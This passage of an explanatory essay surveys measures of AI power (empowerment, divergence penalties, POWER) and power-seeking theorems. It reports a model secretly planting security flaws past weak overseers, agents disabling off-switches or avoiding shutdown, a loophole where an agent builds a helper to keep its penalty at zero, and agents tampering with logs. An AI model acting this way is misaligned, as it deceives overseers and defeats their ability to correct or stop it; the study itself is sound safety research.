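where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough that the agent always takes the safe action. If λ₀ is 0, λ̄ is 1 and η is 0.3, the rate of harm over 300 steps can exceed the target by at most 1.4 percentage points. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It does require that the safe action never does harm and that someone finds out after each step whether harm occurred, although the guarantee weakens only gradually if this feedback is late or noisy.

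The method was tested on 300 real software problems. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote three solutions to each problem with different amounts of effort. Half the time, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model scored the solutions, and the least thorough one served as the safe action. With no oversight, 55 percent of the chosen solutions had a planted flaw and 29 percent solved the problem. When the safe action was always chosen, none had a planted flaw and 12 percent solved the problem. With a target of 5 percent, the method chose solutions with planted flaws in 5.0 percent of cases and solved 14.3 percent of the problems.

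The method met its target, but the overseers contributed little. If we ignored them and randomly chose the most thorough solution 9 percent of the time and the safe one otherwise, we would also let flaws through in 5 percent of cases, and we would solve about 13.5 percent of the problems. The guarantee comes mainly from choosing the safe action often enough, so it can hold even when the overseers can barely recognise a flaw.

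The results were more encouraging in text adventures that record unethical acts. In one game, a target of 10 percent cut the rate of avoidable violations from 21.5 to 10.9 percent, while the average reward fell only from 54 to 49. In a gridworld where the number of animals the agent might harm varied with the seasons, the agent earned a total reward of 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with a fixed one, at nearly the same rate of harm.

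Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. This is a serious limitation for anyone worried about AI power, because an agent that seizes control of its servers one time in 100 still meets a target failure rate of 1 percent.

### Did low divergence mean low power?

Most of these experiments didn't measure power. The SafeLife score covered green cells, and Laidlaw and colleagues measured true reward. The most direct evidence about power comes from the off-switch test in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, where the agent could reach its goal only by disabling the switch. The agent left the switch alone and gave up the task reward under the full penalty, but disabled the switch when penalized only for losses.

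Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference between the two kinds of penalty when they used inaction since the start as the baseline. But the two groups got opposite results when the baseline was the starting state, and only Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the switch alone. Krakovna and colleagues also mention that their finding doesn't hold in another off-switch world, where the switch leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

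Alexander Turner later included attainable utility preservation in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The off-switch result supports that aim, but it concerns a single decision in a tiny world. None of these agents could gather money, tools or influence over a long period. Stepwise inaction is also weakest against this kind of gradual accumulation, because each gain becomes part of the next baseline.

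A penalty can even give an agent a reason to seek power. Krakovna warns on AXRP that an agent with an incentive to interfere may try to control its environment to keep it stable and stop people from using up options. The agent that took the sushi off the belt did this on a small scale. A more capable agent with the same penalty could keep its divergence from the starting state low by preventing everyone else from changing anything.

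Armstrong's objection about a second agent applies even with a better baseline. Suppose that after doing nothing, an agent could earn 10 points for one auxiliary goal or 6 for another. Instead, it builds a second agent, which takes over a factory to carry out the main task but leaves the first agent still able to earn 10 or 6. The penalty is |10 − 10| + |6 − 6| = 0, although an AI now controls the factory. A penalty on the first agent's empowerment would also be zero if its own actions could still bring about the same outcomes as before.

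An agent trained to keep its penalty low has a reason to build a helper that leaves the penalty at exactly zero. This would take careful design, because a powerful new agent would usually change what the first agent could achieve. An obedient helper would increase it and a rival would reduce it. Starting the helper may also take only one command, which would add very little to an action-level penalty.

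Comparing states of the world avoids this loophole, but the designer then has to forecast what the second agent will do and include everything it might take over. Another option is to penalise an agent for its own abilities combined with those of everything it builds, but deciding which programs count as its creations is difficult when language-model agents routinely hand work to one another.

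## How capacity and divergence are related mathematically

Capacity is a KL divergence from a particular baseline. That baseline depends only on what the system can do, so it doesn't have to be chosen separately, as it does for divergence measures. This relationship makes it possible to work out when a high score on one measure guarantees a high score on another.

### Capacity as a distance

The crane calculation already used this link, by averaging the KL divergence of each command's results from the overall mix. In general, let Pₐ be the distribution of outcomes after action a, and let M be the agent's own average outcome, which mixes these distributions in proportion to how often the agent takes each action. Then

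I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) D(Pₐ‖M)

Karl and colleagues define empowerment in this form, as the largest value the average can take.

Now replace M with any baseline b. The ratio Pₐ/b equals Pₐ/M times M/b, so its logarithm splits into two parts. Averaging over actions and outcomes gives

Σ p(a) D(Pₐ‖b) = I(A; S′) + D(M‖b)

The largest of several numbers can't be smaller than their average. So if we use the action probabilities that achieve the capacity C, and write M* for the average outcome they produce,

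max over a of D(Pₐ‖b) ≥ C + D(M*‖b)

The left side is the reachable divergence, measured as KL divergence. Choosing among actions at random can't raise it, because a mixture is never further from the baseline than its furthest component. If the agent reacts to what it observes, *a* stands for a whole policy, and the derivation is the same.

When the baseline is M* itself, the last term is zero and the two sides are equal. Every action the agent uses is then equally far from M*, as both of the crane's commands were at 0.531 bits. No unused action is further away, or the agent could raise the mutual information by using it. Therefore

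C = min over b of max over a of D(Pₐ‖b)

Capacity is the smallest worst-case divergence that any baseline can achieve. This is the redundancy–capacity theorem, which *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) attributes to Gallager and Ryabko. The term "redundancy" comes from data compression, where a code designed for outcomes that follow b wastes an average of D(P‖b) bits per outcome if they actually follow P. Geometrically, capacity is the radius of the set of distributions the agent can produce, and M* is the set's centre.

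*Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) describes a stronger version, proved by Merhav and Feder, that covers most of the possible distributions, not only the worst one. Suppose a machine has 2²⁰ buttons (about a million), and each always produces its own distinct outcome, so the machine's capacity is 20 bits. An outcome is within 10 bits of the baseline only if its baseline probability is at least 1 in 1,024. At most 1,024 outcomes can meet that condition, or about one in a thousand of the total. So when a system has a very high capacity, most of what it could do is far from any baseline an analyst might choose.

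### Two sources of divergence

We can check the inequality on System A, the machine with four buttons. Its centre gives each outcome a probability of 0.25. Suppose the baseline probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The button for the common outcome has a divergence of only log₂(1/0.97), or 0.04 bits, and each of the others has log₂(1/0.01), or 6.64 bits. The worst case is therefore 6.64 bits. On the other side of the inequality, the capacity is 2 bits, and the divergence of the centre from the baseline is

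0.25 log₂(0.25/0.97) + 0.75 log₂(0.25/0.01) ≈ 2.99 bits

The total, 4.99 bits, is the average divergence of the four buttons. It is below the worst case because one button changes almost nothing.

System B has a capacity of zero. If its only outcome had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening anyway, its divergence is 9.97 bits, all from the second term. A machine that can bring about any of 1,000 outcomes with certainty, all equally likely in the baseline, also has a worst-case divergence of 9.97 bits, but all from capacity. Worst-case divergence therefore combines how much a system can choose with how far its outcomes are from what would have happened anyway, and you can't tell from the total how much each contributes.

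The inequality also holds for Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL divergence and whose members differ in how much weight they give to outcomes that were rare in the baseline. Van Erven and Harremoës conjectured this extension, and *The Augustin Capacity and Center* (2018) reports a later proof.

### How the rankings can reverse

The link to total variation is looser. Pinsker's inequality, converted to bits, gives

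TV(P, Q) ≤ √(0.35 × D(P‖Q))

For the crane, the centre is an equal chance of left and right. Each command's outcome distribution diverges from it by 0.531 bits, so the total variation distance can be at most 0.43, and it is 0.4. A low capacity therefore guarantees that some baseline is close to everything the system can do, but the real baseline may be far away, as System B shows.

In the other direction, a high capacity doesn't guarantee a high total variation. For example, a music service might be able to recommend any of 2²⁰ songs to a listener who follows one recommendation in ten and otherwise plays nothing. When the listener plays a song, it reveals 20 bits about what the service recommended. Silence reveals nothing, so the capacity is 0.1 × 20 = 2 bits. But if the baseline is silence, no recommendation can change the probability of any event by more than 0.1.

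By comparison, a switch that can reliably open a dam's gate or leave it shut has a capacity of 1 bit and a total variation of 1 from a baseline in which the gate stays shut. The music service has a higher capacity than the switch but a far lower total variation.

KL divergence can rank the switch above the service, as total variation does. Suppose the music would play anyway one time in 1,000, with every song equally likely, and the gate would open anyway one time in 1,000. The worst-case divergence is then about 2.5 bits for the service and 9.97 bits for the switch.

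Both measures also depend on the time horizon. Over ten independent recommendations, the music service has a capacity of 20 bits. The chance that the listener plays at least one song is 65 percent, so the service's total variation rises to 0.65. Capacity can keep growing as the system acts more often, but total variation can never exceed 1.

A large total variation does guarantee some capacity if the system can choose to leave the baseline alone. Suppose it tosses a fair coin to decide between doing that and taking its most disruptive action. An observer who sees only the outcome and guesses which it chose will be wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2. A standard result called Fano's inequality then gives

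C ≥ 1 − h((1 − TV)/2)

where h(q) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability q. For the professor who could threaten to fail Jones, the total variation was 0.98, so the capacity had to be at least 0.92 bits, which is what it was. System B escapes this limit because it can't stay idle. But the guarantee never exceeds 1 bit, so total variation can't distinguish a system with two reliable options from one with a million.

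### When the measures have to agree

Some comparisons of power don't depend on which formula we use. System A is at least as powerful as a machine with only two of A's buttons, because A can do everything that machine can. Oberman formalizes this with a dominance order. An agent's feasible set contains the futures it can induce, represented by the occupancy measures of all its policies. One agent dominates another if its feasible set contains the other's or, equivalently, if it can do at least as well as the other under every utility function.

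A measure is monotone if enlarging the feasible set never lowers the score. Reachable divergence is monotone because a larger set has more candidates for the worst case. Capacity from policies to occupancy measures is monotone because the agent can give any new policy a probability of zero. So the two measures can rank two agents in opposite orders only if the agents are incomparable, meaning that neither feasible set contains the other. Oberman's example is a wealthy person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can. The music service and the dam switch are also incomparable, since the service can't make anything certain and the switch can't choose among a million songs.

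A change to a system can still affect one measure but not another. Giving System B an off switch raises its capacity from 0 to 1 bit but leaves its total variation at 1. Capacity can also stay the same when a system gains a new option. Suppose a robot moves between an office, a warehouse and a control room. One policy spends 90 percent of its time in the office and another spends 90 percent in the warehouse, and each splits the rest evenly between the other two rooms. The capacity from policy to location is 0.67 bits. Now suppose the robot gains a policy that spends 30 percent of its time in the control room and 35 percent in each of the others. This policy's divergence from the centre is only 0.47 bits, which is less than the capacity, so the capacity stays at 0.67 bits even though the robot can now spend six times as long in the control room.

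Oberman counts empowerment among the monotone measures, but the original 2005 version isn't one. In the earlier lamp example, a coin toss decides which button works, and an agent that reads the indicator can make the lamp light with any probability from 0 to 1. Suppose a second agent has two buttons that light the lamp 60 and 40 percent of the time. If we count only whether the lamp lights, the first agent can do everything the second can. But the 2005 definition ignores feedback, so it gives the first agent 0 bits and the second 0.03.

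The dominance order also can't rank two positions in the same world. An occupancy measure includes the starting position, so a robot at a crossroads can't reproduce the future of a robot that is already in a dead end. Under a utility function that rewards only being in the dead end, the robot that starts there does better. The order therefore can't make the maze comparisons that empowerment can. It suits comparisons within one situation, such as Oberman's comparison of different degrees to which a person relies on an adviser.

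### Oberman's four conditions

Incomparable agents still require a numerical measure of power, and Oberman sets four conditions for a good one. It should be prior-free, meaning it doesn't depend on a probability distribution over reward functions. It should measure an agent's ability to make outcomes different, not how good the available outcomes happen to be. It should be calibrated, so that an adviser's power is zero if its messages have no effect and equals a direct agent's power if the person always complies. And it should support a measure of loss, defined as the gap between what a person could originally have attained and what they attain now.

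Oberman judges several measures, including POWER, which Alexander Turner and colleagues defined as the value an optimal agent could obtain from a state, averaged over a distribution of reward functions. The table compares POWER and empowerment with Oberman's own two measures, total variation for the AI and guaranteed value for the person.

| Measure | Prior-free | Steering, not luck | Calibrated | Supports a measure of loss |
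|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | No | No | No verdict | No verdict |
| Empowerment | Yes | Yes | No verdict | No |
| Reachable total variation (the AI's power) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Left to the person's measure |
| Guaranteed value (the person's power) | Yes | Yes | Left to the AI's measure | Yes |

The dominance order meets every condition it can express, but it leaves many pairs unranked.

Oberman objects that a state can have high POWER because the agent receives rewards whatever it does. Whether this happens depends heavily on the distribution of rewards. If every outcome's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, System A's best button gives 0.8 on average and System B's only outcome gives 0.5, so System A sensibly scores higher. If the distribution favours System B's only outcome, with an average reward of 0.9, System B scores higher even though it offers no choice. This luck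 problem therefore arises mostly because POWER requires a distribution of rewards.

The criticism of empowerment is correct in that you can't tell from a fall of 3 bits what a person can no longer attain, although a chain of bounds can connect capacity to people's goals under some assumptions. But total variation has the same limitation, which is why Oberman needs a separate measure for the person. Capacity could replace total variation as the measure for the AI, since it is also zero when the AI's messages have no effect and equals a direct agent's capacity under full compliance. A better argument for total variation is that it provides a guarantee about value. Capacity provides no such guarantee, because a system with no choices has zero capacity but can still burn down the warehouse.

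Total variation doesn't always measure steering either, as System B's score of 1 shows. It does in Oberman's model, because he assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person might do, including carrying on as before. The baseline is then one of the adviser's options, so any positive total variation implies positive capacity.

Oberman's measure of the person's loss has a different problem, because it uses only the person's original utility function. Someone locked in a comfortable room may be guaranteed a pleasant life but have no say in it. Oberman's definition covers this case, because it includes a guaranteed value for every utility function, and many of those functions would rate the room badly. But his measure of loss improves if the room becomes more comfortable, which is the fault he finds in POWER. None of these single numbers meets all four conditions.

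### The geometry of skill learning

Some reinforcement-learning agents learn a set of skills before they receive a task, so that some of the skills may be useful later. They do this by maximising the mutual information between the choice of skill and the states they visit. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, used the link between capacity and divergence to work out what such an agent learns.

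Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are the discounted shares of time it spends in each state. The points for all possible policies fill a region with flat sides and corners, and for every reward function that depends only on the state, at least one optimal policy is at a corner. Maximising mutual information gives probability only to skills at the corners farthest from the average point, so each of these skills is an optimal policy for some reward function.

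But the agent doesn't learn most of the best policies. Barring coincidences, it learns at most as many distinct skills as there are states, because each new skill has to be exactly as far from the centre as the others, and these equal distances soon determine where the centre is. A world with 10 states and 4 actions can have up to 4¹⁰ corners, more than a million, but the agent learns at most 10 skills. In one of Eysenbach and colleagues' three-state worlds, it learns only two. A safety auditor who tested only the skills that achieve the capacity could easily miss a dangerous policy, such as one that sends the robot to the control room.

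Suppose an agent starts from some distribution over states, then learns a reward function and adapts to it. Its loss is the reward it still misses plus the KL divergence between its new distribution and its starting one. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that starting from the centre minimises the worst-case loss over reward functions, and that this worst-case loss equals the capacity. They acknowledge that the result assumes an idealised learner, which can directly adjust how much time it spends in each state. A real agent has to learn how changes in its policy affect which states it visits.

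### Rewarding influence over other agents

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) uses the same link to reward agents for influencing one another. After each action, the program computes how a second agent would have responded to the alternatives. The baseline is the average of these responses, weighted by how likely the first agent was to take each action. The first agent's reward is the KL divergence of the second agent's response to the actual action from this baseline. Averaged over the first agent's actions, the reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions.

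Suppose one agent moves a tenth of the time. A second agent moves with probability 0.9 if the first one moves and 0.1 if it doesn't, so it moves 18 percent of the time overall. The first agent's reward is 1.79 bits when it moves and 0.04 bits when it stays still, for an average of 0.21 bits. Jaques and colleagues expected a reward for each action to make learning easier than a reward based on the average, because the agent can tell which of its actions had the influence.

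The experiments used two games for five agents. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick them too fast. The table gives the group's total reward under each method's best settings. "Inequity aversion" is an earlier method that penalises unequal rewards and requires agents to see each other's rewards.

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
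|---|---|---|
| Standard learning | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, with each agent predicting the others | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward beat standard learning, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. The best runs with influence through actions used related measures instead of KL divergence, so they are weaker evidence for this formula.

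In Cleanup, one agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so the others could tell from its movements when there were apples they couldn't see. In a separate test, one agent was trapped in a box and another could either let it out or go on eating apples. The free agent never opened the box with standard learning, but opened it in 88 percent of trials with the influence reward.

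The influence reward has two limits as a measure of power. First, it uses the agent's current policy, so it estimates realised information rather than capacity. Second, its baseline is an average of the second agent's responses to the first agent's usual behaviour, although Jaques and colleagues describe it as what the second agent would do if it ignored the first. If the first agent always stood in a doorway, the reward would be zero, even if everyone else had to walk around the building.

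Influence in these games mostly helped the agents being influenced. When agents could send messages, those that were influenced more tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues explain that a listener could ignore messages that didn't help it. They warn that influence through actions may not be cooperative, since an agent can also change what another does by getting in its way.

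## Does a high score predict that an agent will seek power?

We need an assumption about a system's goals to predict from its power whether it will seek more, and neither empowerment nor divergence from a baseline includes one. Turner's POWER does, and several theorems based on it show which actions most goals would favour.

### Average success over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent a goal by a reward function R, which gives each state a number, and define

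POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the largest total discounted reward an agent could collect under R from state s onwards, and γ is the discount factor. Attainable utility preservation uses the same kind of values but penalises changes in them. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change the reward it gets there. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step, so that POWER stays finite for an agent that cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER.

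### One final state against three

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it switches itself off for good. If it goes right, it enters a hall with three rooms, picks one and stays there for good. We don't know the robot's goal, so we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

A robot that has gone left receives the off state's reward at every step, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. A robot in the hall can pick the best of three rooms. The highest of k independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages k/(k + 1), so the hall's POWER is 3/4.

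If the robot is patient, it should go right whenever the best of the four final states is one of the rooms. Each final state is equally likely to be the best, so this happens with probability 3/4. For a less patient robot, the reward for standing in the hall also matters, and the probability that it should go right is 1/2 + γ/4, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, that is 72.5 percent.

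The robot's empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, in the hall and 0 when it is off. Its reachable divergence, measured here as total variation between final states, depends on the baseline.

| Measure | Left (off) | Right (hall) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being the best choice for a patient robot | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| POWER | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Empowerment | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Reachable divergence, if the baseline is the off state | 0 | 1 |
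| Reachable divergence, if the baseline is a random room | 1 | 0.67 |
| Reachable divergence, if all four final states are equally likely in the baseline | 0.75 | 0.75 |

### What the theorem proves

The counting argument doesn't need uniform rewards. Take any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 3 and 0, and give one to each final state. There are 24 ways to do this. The off state gets the 10 in 6 of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. Goals that favour going right therefore outnumber the others by three to one, whichever four different rewards we choose.

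Turner and colleagues prove a general version for patient agents. Suppose two actions lead to separate sets of final states, and the first set contains a relabelled copy of the second. Then the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the second action is. A similar theorem applies to POWER. Designers often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent cannot leave, so if a patient agent could reach several other final states, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most rearrangements.

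Most goals can still favour the position with less POWER. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one path leads to a position with access to three final states and a POWER of 3/4. Another path leads to a position with access to only two of those states and a POWER of 2/3. But the first path is best for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for an agent that wants either of the two states that both paths can reach.

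### Does it carry over to empowerment and divergence?

At a simple fork, empowerment gives the same ranking as the theorem. If every action has a certain result and the two sides lead to separate final states, the number of final states on each side is 2 to the power of its empowerment E, for a horizon long enough to reach them. A patient robot with randomly assigned rewards therefore goes right with probability

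2^E(right) / [2^E(right) + 2^E(left)] = 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4

But the random rewards are an extra assumption, because the definition of empowerment doesn't include rewards. The formula also fails when the two sides share final states, as in the detour, or when actions have uncertain results.

Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment is measured at only one horizon at a time. Suppose an agent chooses between two dinners and then sees one of two films. In one case it chooses the film separately, and in the other its dinner determines the film. In both cases it can reach two states at each step, so its empowerment is 1 bit at either horizon, even though it has more control when it can choose the film separately. Turner and colleagues accept that measuring capacity over whole trajectories might fix this. It would in this example, where the agent would have 2 bits with separate choices and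 1 bit without them.

No comparable result holds for divergence. The theorem works because rearranging the rewards leaves the set of options unchanged, whereas a baseline singles out particular outcomes. If the robot would otherwise end up in a random room, switching itself off takes it as far from the baseline as possible, but only a quarter of goals favour this. If the baseline is instead one certain final state, three quarters of goals lead the robot elsewhere. This is because there are three other final states, and the robot gains nothing from the deviation itself.

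### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents rarely find the best possible policy. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* includes a theorem for agents that come close. If a robot always gets within 0.1 of the best average reward, its POWER in the hall is at least 0.65, still higher than the 0.5 it has when off.

POWER can be misleading for agents that are further from optimal. In a 2020 talk under his online name, TurnTrout, Turner imagined a person about to be shot by a dozen soldiers. The person's POWER might still be high, because some strange series of twitches might incapacitate the soldiers. Turner's solution was to average over what the person's own way of making decisions could achieve, rather than what the best possible policies could achieve.

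*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as a training program that takes a reward function, is retargetable if rearranging its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If each setting that sends the agent left has n rearrangements that send it right, and no two of those settings share a rearrangement, then at least n times as many settings send it right as left. At the fork, we can swap the off state's reward with that of any of the three rooms, so n is 3. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that goes left whatever its settings, because that agent isn't retargetable.

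Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player searches a temple for treasure. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, even when items elsewhere are rewarded. An algorithm that explored better might stay in the first room to collect a key, but it would leave to fetch a sword if the rewards for keys and swords were swapped. They speculate that training methods become more retargetable as they improve. If so, a weak agent's failure to seek power is not very reassuring, because the agent may have been unable to learn to seek it.

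### Goals learned in training

Training doesn't pick goals at random, and an agent may not learn the goal its designers rewarded. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore considers only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the goals of getting the coin and reaching the end fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

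Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a random goal from those that fit its training. It then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. From there it can't return to any state it visited in training. Training didn't limit the rewards of the states ahead, so the swapping argument applies again. If the agent is patient enough and there are n states it could keep revisiting, avoiding shutdown is the better choice under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals.

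For the robot at the fork, n is 3, so the guaranteed share is 3/4. The actual share is much higher, because Krakovna and Kramar count the reward for shutdown only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model the agent keeps receiving it. With random rewards and a discount factor of 0.9, shutdown is the best choice for only about 1 goal in 15,000. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. If rewards ranged evenly from −1 to 1, one goal in eight would give all three rooms negative rewards, and shutdown would be the best choice for most of those goals. The result therefore depends heavily on how the modeller represents shutdown.

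The assumption that the new situation has nothing in common with training is also strong. It wouldn't hold for an agent that had received many shutdown requests in training. Thorstad argues more generally that training agents on a broader range of situations makes them less likely to learn the wrong goal.

### What the theorems leave unproved

Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that their theorems mainly concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which is much less than disempowering humanity. For example, a robot that stays on so that it can sit in one of three rooms hasn't taken anything from anyone. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options,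 because it might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

The choice of goals to average over is another problem. After Turner's talk, an audience member, habryka, objected that if we sampled only goals that favour being unable to do things, the agent would shut itself off. Turner replied that one could use a neutral distribution over rewards in a world with finitely many states. The theorem covers every distribution, by counting rearrangements. But counting each rearrangement once is also a choice, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others.

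Thorstad makes a similar point about developers, who choose rewards on purpose. Suppose they succeed in giving the off state the highest reward 90 percent of the time, and the rewards are random otherwise. The robot then goes right only 7.5 percent of the time, although 18 of the 24 arrangements still favour going right. Turner and colleagues answer that good rewards may be hard to specify. That may be true, but it is a claim about the difficulty of alignment that the theorem doesn't establish.

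In his 2026 paper, Thorstad illustrates the problem with a man who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three of the four outcomes are crimes, so most ways of reassigning his values among the outcomes would make him a criminal. But a decent man doesn't become more likely to commit a crime because he could commit more kinds of crime.

Thorstad also suggests replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland had 1,000 states, the chance that a patient robot should go right would fall from 75 percent to about 0.3 percent. The robot's empowerment would rise to 9.97 bits on the left, compared with 1.58 on the right. If these numbers predict behavior, developers could make an agent safe by giving it a Dreamland. But if a capable agent would see all the states in Dreamland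 as much the same, the number of states doesn't predict what it will do, and the original argument about shutdown is weaker too.

This objection is hard to answer, and it applies to empowerment as much as to POWER. Like the coloured lamp on the dam's control panel, Dreamland adds outcomes that few real goals would distinguish. A defender of these measures could merge such outcomes before counting, but would need to know something about the agent's goals to decide which ones to merge.

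Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that advanced systems would understand why disempowering people is wrong. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But understanding why an act is wrong may not stop a system from attempting it, since the agents that tried to tamper with logs in July 2026 could probably have explained why tampering was wrong.

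### Options that cannot be ranked without a goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea. He describes a position by the lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that an agent can choose from there. He assumes that the agent maximises its expected utility, but he assumes almost nothing about what it values. He assumes only that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it likes, that any pattern of utilities is possible, and that it isn't indifferent to everything.

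If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose the first. This applies to survival if a living agent could get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would accept at least a small risk to get it.

Most real choices involve giving up some options to get others, and then we may need to know the agent's goal to predict its choice. In a small version of an example from one of Tarsney's proofs, there are four possible outcomes. With a veto, an agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. With a boost, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

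An easy-to-please agent gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth a utility of 0. Its expected utility is 1 with the veto and 5/6 with the boost, so it chooses the veto. A hard-to-please agent gives only one outcome a utility of 1. Its expected utility is 1/3 with the veto and 1/2 with the boost, so it chooses the boost. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict in every case which one an agent is more likely to choose, unless we know more about where its goals come from.

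A numerical measure can still compare the veto and the boost. The veto has a capacity of 0.42 bits, twice the boost's 0.21. If the four outcomes are equally likely in the baseline, both have a reachable total variation of 0.25. If the agent's utilities are also independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the veto and the boost each give it an expected utility of 0.6 on average, and it is equally likely to prefer either one. An auditor who expected agents to choose the veto for its higher capacity would therefore be wrong for half of them.

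Near-absolute power is different because we can rank it without knowing the agent's goal. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. An agent that could pick any of the four outcomes would get a utility of 1 whether it was easy or hard to please. However, we still can't tell how much the agent would risk to reach this position without knowing its goal. A hard-to-please agent with the boost has an expected utility of 1/2, so it would accept up to a 50 percent risk of an outcome worth 0 for a chance of full control. An easy-to-please agent with the veto already has a utility of 1, so it would risk nothing.

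The argument is therefore strongest for a system with a real chance of controlling almost everything, which is also the case that worries people most. Tarsney thinks the argument may reveal relatively little about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for near-absolute power and trying to gain more power is risky.

Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any toppings another suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. But when people want different things and refuse to give way, one person's power comes at least partly at another's expense.

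### Opportunity, incentive and behaviour

Empowerment and reachable divergence both describe opportunities. POWER does too, although the goals in its formula can make it look like an incentive.

An incentive is the extra reward that an agent with a particular goal would get from one action instead of another. Suppose the robot's reward is 0.9 for being off and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for the three rooms. A patient robot then has an incentive of 0.3 per step to switch itself off, even though the hall has more POWER and more empowerment. The theorems count how many goals create an incentive to keep options open. To predict an agent's behavior from that count, we have to know how likely each goal is and how well the agent pursues it.

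Realised information and realised divergence describe what an agent did, but they can be just as high when the agent does exactly what someone asked. Observed rates of power-seeking in language-model agents therefore depend on what each task required. Oberman's worst-case measure doesn't need a distribution over rewards, but without one it can't give the probability that an adviser would choose its worst policy.

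## Measurements on language-model agents

Researchers have tried both kinds of measure on language models that browse websites and run computers. EELMA estimates an agent's control from its text logs, without a description of the task. SysAdmin, a benchmark that puts models in charge of a Linux computer, compares the access a model takes with the minimum the task requires.

### Estimating control from text logs

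*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) describes EELMA, a method intended to evaluate agents without hundreds of handwritten tasks. Song and colleagues also worried that task-based benchmarks would miss abilities nobody had thought to test. EELMA uses records of what an agent saw, did and later saw.

EELMA estimates how much information an action gives about the situation a random number of steps later, given the current situation, and averages this over the situations the agent encounters. The result is realised information rather than capacity, because the actions come from the agent's own policy.

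A text model first turns each page and action into a short list of numbers, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" should end up close together. Two classifiers then each receive a page from the logs and a batch of 256 later pages, and learn to pick the one that really followed. The first classifier sees only the current page, while the second also sees the action. The difference between the scores they give the true later page approximates

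log₂ [P(later page | current page, action) / P(later page | current page)]

and the estimate is the average of this difference.

Suppose an agent at a login page reaches the administrator's panel on 2 visits out of 10 overall, but on 8 out of 10 after typing a particular password. When the agent reaches the panel after typing that password, the difference in log probability is log₂(0.8/0.2), or 2 bits. When it doesn't, the difference is log₂(0.2/0.8), or −2 bits. The average over visits where it types that password is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits.

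Song and colleagues checked EELMA on two text games small enough to calculate exact values, a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Its estimates for individual positions had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the exact values. When another language model reworded the descriptions, simple counting failed because it treated each wording as a new situation. In the grid, the typical error was 0.30 bits for counting and 0.05 for EELMA. The Tower of Hanoi results are less reassuring, since in one comparison with reworded text EELMA's average estimate was 0.025 bits when the true value was 0.295.

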